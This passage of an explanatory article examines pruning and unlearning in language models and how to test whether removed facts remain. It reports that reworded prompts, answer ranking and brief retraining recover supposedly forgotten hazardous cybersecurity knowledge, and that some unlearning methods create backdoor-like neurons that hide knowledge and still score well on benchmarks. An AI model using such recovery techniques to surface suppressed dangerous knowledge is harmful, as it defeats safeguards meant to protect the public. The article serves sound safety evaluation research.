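| 2 of every 4 | 42% | 0.2% | 31.4% | 103.0 |
| Adaptive | 43% | 25.2% | 56.7% | 19.1 |

The fixed patterns almost eliminated recall, but they also damaged the model more generally, raising perplexity at least sixfold. The adaptive row is better evidence about facts in particular. Recall fell by half, while the MMLU score fell by about a quarter, or by 40% if we subtract the 25% that guessing would give. Factual recall therefore declined somewhat more than multiple-choice performance. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, even the adaptive method cut the trivia score from 32.4% to 2.1%, with 46% of the weights removed.

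On this evidence, a model pruned without retraining loses many of its facts somewhere between 30% and 45% sparsity, depending on the model and the method. Removing whole neurons does damage at lower sparsity. The table gives Martra's results for Llama-3.2-3B, also without retraining. For comparison, it includes HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible continuations.

| Neurons removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
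|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.1% | 73.6% | 9.3 |
| 10% | 43.3% | 68.5% | 11.9 |
| 20% | 29.1% | 61.6% | 15.9 |
| 30% | 23.1% | 52.3% | 23.4 |

With 20% of the neurons removed, the model's MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it still chose the right continuation most of the time. MMLU also tests reasoning and the ability to handle the question format, so the table doesn't isolate the loss of factual knowledge. Martra suggests that neurons whose read weights have a small range, which his method removes first, mainly store knowledge. Ablating those neurons in the intact model and testing its recall of individual facts would check this more directly.

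Wanda's formula may partly explain why facts are vulnerable. The inputs to the matrix of write weights are the neurons' activations. If a neuron fires only on questions about Ireland, and none of the sample texts mention Ireland, its activation stays close to zero. All its write weights then score near zero, so Wanda removes them. The result is close to a permanent zero ablation of a neuron that the model may need to produce "Dublin". Kodathala and Vunnam used 128 sample texts, which can cover only a tiny share of what a model has learned.

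An experiment with languages supports this explanation. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half of Qwen3-8B's weights with Wanda, using English sample texts. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points on English questions and by 21.3 on Swahili questions. Using sample texts in the test's language recovered much of the loss.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether pruning had erased the answers that the model stopped giving. They used questions that the intact model could answer both freely and as multiple choice. For 28% of these, the pruned model no longer produced the right answer but still picked it from a list. For these questions, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5. When the model always chose its most likely token, pruning cut accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share of questions with a right answer among ten random samples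 fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

Some of these failures are mild. The intact model produced "Around 1427" when asked when the Azores were discovered, and the pruned model produced "the 15th century". The second answer counted as wrong, although it is compatible with the right answer.

The prompts in this experiment included a passage containing the answer, so the experiment measured reading more than recall. The same is true of the question-answering test that Sengupta and colleagues used when advising developers to prune less than 40% for such tasks. Pruning could affect stored facts differently, since a model that has lost a fact can't look it up in the prompt. Model size also matters. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning damaged multiple-choice answers at least as much as free-form ones, possibly because a small model has fewer duplicates of what it knows.

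## Why removing neurons is not unlearning, and how to test what remains

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves like one that never saw certain data. The standard of comparison is a second model that someone trains from scratch on everything except that data. Write D for the full training data, F for the part to forget, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if

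U(A(D), F) and A(D without F) have the same probability distribution

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data usually start from different random weights and go through the texts in a different order, so they end with different weights. An exact method has to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would, but it doesn't have to reproduce one particular retrained model.

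Retraining a large model after every request costs too much, so most methods change the existing weights and try to match the behavior of a model retrained without the data. Some methods instead train a model to refuse requests for harmful information, which *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) calls "heuristic" unlearning. A model could refuse every time and still fail to match the retrained model, which would never have learned the information.

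Under this standard, a model can unlearn a text and still state the facts in it. If F is a single encyclopedia article on Ireland, the retrained model will still learn from thousands of other pages that Dublin is the capital. Removing the fact requires F to include every text from which a model could learn or infer it, including news reports about the Irish parliament meeting in Dublin.

The retrained model would still have been trained on text that identifies Dublin and Cork as Irish cities, so it might predict either one. If an ablation pushes "Dublin" down to rank 15,000, the altered model doesn't behave like the retrained one. A very low rank can even be a sign that the fact is still in the model and something is suppressing it.

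### What removal leaves behind

Holding a neuron's activation at zero doesn't meet this standard, because the saved model still has its original weights. Deleting the neuron does remove what its weights held, but other neurons often support the same answer, and later layers can make up for part of the loss.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Of the 18 facts they tested, 15 took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Dai and colleagues picked only about four neurons per fact in BERT.

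One of the facts was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that took part in recalling this, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, as the author. It could apparently still use everything else it had learned about the novel. A model that had never read who wrote the book might make a similar guess, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the link to García Márquez is gone.

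Deleting a neuron can also remove too much. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" to the stream for two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A model retrained without texts on hacking would still learn about the Gospel. Deleting this neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools also weakens the model's support for the Gospel answer, while other neurons may still support the name of the tool.

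A wrong answer isn't enough to show that a model has unlearned a fact. Suppose five neurons add 2, 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 to the logit of "Dublin", and the logits of "London" and "Paris" are 1 and 0.5. A developer deletes the two strongest neurons. The table compares the edited model with one that never learned the link, in which nothing supports "Dublin".

| Model | Logits (Dublin, London, Paris) | Dublin | London | Paris |
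|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.8, 1, 0.5) | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| Two neurons deleted | (0.8, 1, 0.5) | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Never learned the link | (0, 1, 0.5) | 19% | 51% | 31% |

Both altered models answer "London", so a test that only counts correct answers gives them the same score. But in the model with deleted neurons, "Dublin" is still a close second, because the three remaining neurons add 0.8 to its logit. The tests below are meant to detect such remainders. They are listed roughly in order of how much access to the model they need.

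### Asking in other ways

A tester can start by asking for the same fact in different words, which requires no access to the weights. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), Microsoft Research reports that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting and still retain the information. The results changed when the researchers altered the questions and used strategic prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), they recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, though the typical rate was probably lower.

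A reworded prompt can give away part of the answer. "Which city on the Liffey is the capital of Ireland?" narrows the choice for any model that has learned which cities are on that river. To measure this effect, the tester can run the same prompts on a model that was not trained on the data. If that model answers "Dublin" 30% of the time, a 35% rate in the altered model is weak evidence that the fact remained.

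Another problem is how the test counts answers. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested several unlearned models with four-option questions on biological knowledge that someone could misuse. The questions came in their original form, reworded, and with unrelated filler text in front. The paper scored each model both by the option in its written output and by the option with the highest logit. When the output didn't contain a readable choice, the model received 25%, the score expected from guessing.

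A model that has merely stopped answering in the expected format therefore looks the same as a model that has to guess. The paper found that this explained the low accuracy of some of the unlearned models. Ablation can create the same ambiguity, since zeroing the wrong neurons can stop a model from producing any usable answers.

A failure to find the fact is also hard to interpret, because a question can be worded in many ways and the tester may have missed one that works. If ten new wordings all fail, the fact is more likely to be gone, but this doesn't prove it.

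### Ranking the possible answers

If a tester can see the model's probabilities, they can check how the model ranks the correct answer even when it outputs something else. For an answer of several tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the score is the log probability of the whole text:

log P(answer) = log P(t₁ | question) + log P(t₂ | question, t₁) + …

The tester computes this for each option and sees which one scores highest. Each extra token lowers the total, so long answers are at a disadvantage unless the tester corrects for length, for example by dividing the total by the number of tokens.

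Suppose an unlearned model responds to the question about Ireland with garbled text. It gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.4% and "Cork", "Galway" and "Limerick" 0.1% each. A test that scores only the output text would mark the answer wrong, even though the model still gives "Dublin" four times the probability of each of the other cities.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test with 1,987 questions, to test publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Infobae reports that on the standard version, in which the model picks an option, accuracy fell towards guessing while general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then ranked the answers by the probability each model assigned to their text. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still ranked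 first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The ranking result fits this conclusion, but the baseline of 25%, which is how often guessing would put the correct answer first, may be too low. Correct answers to multiple-choice questions are often more plausible or more carefully worded than the others, so any good language model might favor them. Testing only questions that the original model got right makes this problem worse, because it keeps the questions where such cues worked. Testing a model trained without any texts on hacking would show how much of the result comes from these cues.

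Infobae points out two limits of the study. It covered public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones, although Shone and Dunlap did the work in Anthropic's fellowship program, and it didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. Ranking the right answer first among four options is much easier than producing it without a list.

Wen and colleagues found a related gap in pruned models, which could no longer produce some answers but still picked them from a list. In Shone and Dunlap's study, the models failed at choosing a letter, but many succeeded at ranking the answer texts. Testing with only one question format is therefore not a safe way to measure what a model has lost.

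### Reading the internal states

An answer may be present in the residual stream even if it has little influence on the output. To look for it, testers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the stream's vector x at one layer and estimates whether it contains a certain piece of information. A simple probe has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·x + c))

where the tester fits v and c to labeled examples. The examples might be statements about capitals, half of them true and half false. If the probe then tells true from false on new statements, something in the stream distinguishes them. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* used probes in this way and took high accuracy as a sign that the model still encodes information it doesn't output.

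A probe can overestimate or underestimate the information a model can still use. It may learn the facts from its own training examples, so the tester has to check it on facts that weren't among them. It may also pick up information that the model never uses. A simple probe can miss information that the model encodes in a more complicated way. Running the same procedure on a model that never saw the data gives a baseline for the first two problems but doesn't help detect information the probe misses.

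The result of a probe after an ablation also depends on where the tester places it. Suppose a developer deletes neurons in layer 20. A probe at layer 15 will find whatever it found before, because the deletion can't change the stream at an earlier layer. If the stream already carries "Dublin" at layer 15, the deleted neurons weren't where the model retrieved the fact, and other neurons in later layers could still use it.

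Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in the 23 models before and after unlearning. In one of the two patterns Infobae describes, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity texts than they did before unlearning, but remain weak on other texts. They add noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer without removing the knowledge behind it. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular kind of input triggers.

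In the other pattern, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. This pattern appeared with gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the texts to forget, and with three related methods. The damage also extended to texts unrelated to cybersecurity.

In both patterns, the developers set out to remove something, but training added a signal that outweighed or opposed the old one. Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero, by contrast, does remove its contribution, and the knowledge that remains is in neurons the experimenter didn't touch.

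The methods with the backdoor-like pattern also scored best on the standard test. Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that really removed the information might do worse on today's benchmarks, because the information is connected to other topics and removing it would damage those too. If they are right, choosing a method by its benchmark score favors methods that hide knowledge.

### Relearning

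The most demanding test is to retrain the altered model briefly and see how quickly the lost knowledge returns. The idea is older than computers. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his results in 1885, memorized lists of syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and measured how much less time he needed to learn them again. He called the difference "savings". For a language model, it is

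savings = 1 − (steps the altered model needs) / (steps a model that never knew needs)

In the Dublin example, suppose each training step moves the three logits directly, by a tenth of the error signal. "Dublin" overtakes "London" after 2 steps in the model with two deleted neurons, and after 9 steps in the model that never learned the link. The savings are 1 − 2/9, or 78%, although both models gave the same wrong answer at the start.

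Researchers have often left out the comparison model, which makes the result hard to interpret. A well-known early example for neurons is *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024). Lo et al. fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to mark names in a text, such as those of people and places. To find the neurons for place names, they compared each neuron's average activation on words labeled as places with its average on other words. They then zeroed the weights of the half of the neurons with the largest differences and trained the model on the same task again.

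The table gives averages over three runs, for all kinds of names. Precision is the share of the names the model marked that were right, and recall is the share of real names it found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.937 |
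| Half the neurons pruned | 0.019 | 0.147 | 0.034 |
| Two epochs of retraining | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Eight epochs of retraining | 0.922 | 0.934 | 0.928 |

Two epochs of training restored nearly all of the lost performance. Lo and colleagues also found that the concept moved towards earlier layers, often into neurons that had responded to similar words before the pruning. Many of these neurons came to respond to a mixture of their old concept and the new one.

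The experiment shows that a pruned model can regain an ability, but not that the ability survived the pruning, because the retraining data consisted of texts with labeled names and so taught the task again. The original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs on the same data, so recovering in two epochs isn't clearly faster than learning from the start.

Lo and colleagues also ran a control on another model, DistilGPT2, in which they pruned half of its neurons at random. This lowered its F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than pruning the neurons for place names had caused. After eight epochs of retraining, the score was 0.453, slightly above the original, so the model could relearn the task whichever neurons it had lost. The researchers note that recovery was slower after random pruning and take this as a sign that the fast recovery is specific to concept neurons. But the randomly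 pruned model also started from a lower score, which could explain some of the difference.

The distinction is important for judging whether the model has unlearned anything. It may not matter much to a developer who publishes the model's weights, because anyone with suitable data can restore the ability either way.

### Retraining on other facts

Researchers can test for remaining knowledge without teaching the model the answers by retraining it on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in a 2024 paper, as described by 凤凰网. They divided the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, so that nobody could infer one group from the other. After they retrained the model on one group, its accuracy on the other returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

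To see why this is stronger evidence, suppose a developer has tried to remove a model's knowledge of capitals, and a tester retrains the model on the capitals of France, Spain and Italy. Those examples don't reveal the capital of Ireland, so if the model now answers "Dublin", either its weights still linked Ireland to Dublin or it guessed. To rule out guessing, the tester can give the same retraining to a model that never learned any capitals. This control also shows how much of the improvement comes from practice with the question format.

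The control is easiest to build with invented facts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* uses TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. Researchers train a model on this set and then try to remove the information. Since ordinary text doesn't mention these authors, any model that hasn't been trained on TOFU has no information about them and can serve as the control.

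In an abstract that the research program MATS lists on its site, Deeb and Roger warn that tests using invented facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. A model learns the invented facts in a short additional phase of training, but it learns real facts throughout its main training, which may make them harder to remove. A method that removes facts about an invented author in TOFU could therefore still fail to remove facts about Dublin.

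### Hidden and erased knowledge in a toy model

In a large model, nobody can inspect the weights and see whether a fact is still there. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore studied networks small enough to read. Each network had two layers and received a list of true or false values. It had to decide whether they satisfied a formula such as

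(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H) or …

Each bracket is a clause, and each clause stands for one fact. After training, some neurons in the first layer have large positive weights for the variables of a particular clause, so a person can see from the weights which clauses the network has learned. Other neurons suppress false positives.

Kodama and colleagues made these networks forget one clause while still recognizing the others. They compared three methods:

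- Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on examples of the clause.
- The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.
- Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only examples without the clause.

They tuned the methods on one such formula until the network no longer recognized the clause at all. Then they retrained the networks and counted the epochs each needed to recognize 80% of the clause's cases again, up to 60. The table gives the medians. The last column is the cosine distance between the clause's weights before and after the erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 a right angle.

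| Method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of networks didn't recover) | 0.000 to 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% didn't recover) | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | None recovered | 0.989 to 1.013 |

Gradient ascent and the task vector barely changed the weights, even though the network stopped recognizing the clause. In many cases, the network recognized the clause again after retraining on data that contained no example of it. Those data couldn't have taught it the clause, so this recovery, unlike the one in DistilBERT, is evidence that the knowledge had remained.

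The distilled network is close to a model that never learned the clause, because it was trained from scratch and saw no examples of it. It needed 17 epochs to learn the clause. Relative to that baseline, the savings are 59% for gradient ascent and 41% for the task vector. Even the distilled network eventually learned the clause when it trained on nothing else, which confirms that eventual recovery is weak evidence that a network retained the clause. The better evidence is how much faster it learns the clause than the distilled network does.

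Oddly, the distilled network never recovered when it trained on all the clauses, including the erased one. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new network had organized its weights around the other clauses and had trouble fitting in another. If so, its resistance to relearning comes partly from how it was built, not only from the missing knowledge. A network trained from scratch without the clause would then be a cleaner control.

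They also asked why unrelated training brings a clause back. It might shake the weights at random until the clause happens to work again, or it might push them back to where they were. Let d₀ be the step from the erased weights to the original ones, and d the step that the retraining took. They split d into a part along d₀ and a part at right angles to it, and computed

parallel fraction = (length of the part along d₀) / (length of d)

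The averages were between 0.91 and 1.00. For a clause with four variables, a step in a random direction would give about 0.42 on average, so random steps are an unlikely explanation. A plausible cause is that clauses share neurons, so restoring a neuron for one clause restores it for the others too.

The fraction isn't conclusive, because it ignores whether the weights moved towards the original or away from it. The variables in a clause also play the same role, so their weights may tend to rise and fall together whatever the training data. And a network with a few clauses is very different from a language model. Kodama and colleagues leave the question of whether their results carry over to future work.

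There is similar evidence from language models that matching behavior isn't enough to show unlearning. In one experiment, researchers started with a model trained on both the data to keep and the data to forget. They trained it further to copy the logits of an "oracle" trained only on the data to keep, until the two behaved almost identically. The copy would then have passed any unlearning test based only on outputs. But when the researchers trained both on the skill to be forgotten, the copy learned it much faster than the oracle did, and much faster than a model that had learned to copy the oracle from random starting weights.

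Selective pruning would need the same test. The neurons it removes can't recover, but the ones that remain were also trained on the original data. An experimenter could prune one model to remove its ability to write Python, prune the same number of randomly chosen neurons from a model that never saw any Python, and train both on a little Python code. The control is pruned too because a damaged model may learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to Python.

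### Training a model so that knowledge can be removed

All the methods so far start with a finished model, in which knowledge of one topic is mixed with everything else. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that goes beyond the data listed for removal. They propose instead to separate dangerous information from the rest during training.

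The simplest way to meet the standard of unlearning is to leave the information out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of open models and found that this made them more resistant to later tampering. A model trained this way never learns the information, except from texts that the filter misses. But it also can't provide that information to people who have a good reason to use it.

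Another approach trains on the data but controls which weights learn from it. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Under gradient routing, developers reserve part of the network for a chosen topic and label the texts that belong to it. In a simple version, each weight w changes by

Δw = −η × m × gradient

where η is the learning rate. On a text about the chosen topic, m is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others. These texts therefore never directly change the rest of the model. The mask here applies to gradients during training, whereas the mask in an ablation experiment applies to activations while the finished model runs.

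*Beyond Data Filtering*, a December 2025 paper, describes a method called selective gradient masking (SGTM). According to Anthropic's summary, the method localizes dangerous knowledge in a subset of a model's parameters so that developers can easily remove it after training. If it works as intended, developers don't have to search for the neurons that hold the knowledge, as they usually would in an ablation study, because they decided in advance where it would go.

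In the Dublin example, suppose a developer had labeled every text about Irish cities, and the five neurons that support "Dublin" were all in the reserved part. Deleting that part would lower the word's logit to 0, as in the model that never learned the link, because no weaker neurons elsewhere would contribute the remaining 0.8.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several topics. Its method, Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), isolates dangerous knowledge in modules that a developer can switch on or off, so one trained model can serve people with different permissions. For example, a company could switch the cybersecurity module on for a vetted security researcher and off for everyone else.

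Switching a module off is a form of ablation and, like any other mask, leaves the module's weights in the file. Switching it off is enough if users can only reach the model through the company's servers. If the company publishes the weights, it has to delete the module first.

Deletion comes close to unlearning only if the knowledge really stayed in the module. There are several ways in which it could have spread:

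- Some texts on the topic may have no label, so the rest of the model learns from them in the ordinary way.
- Some knowledge belongs to more than one topic. A course on network administration teaches much of what an attacker needs to know.
- During training, the ordinary neurons may come to rely on signals from the module. Deleting it would then also damage abilities that the developer wanted to keep.

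A relearning test can measure the leakage. The natural control is a model of the same size trained on data with the topic filtered out. If the model without its module takes about as long to learn the topic as the filtered one, there is little sign that any knowledge of it remained. If it learns much faster, part of the knowledge was outside the module.

AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, describes it as early research. It has tested the method only on fairly small models, with up to five billion parameters, and no production model uses it yet. Developers have to choose the topics before training begins, so GRAM could suit a stable category such as knowledge of cyberattacks, but it couldn't help with a request, made after training, to forget one person's data.
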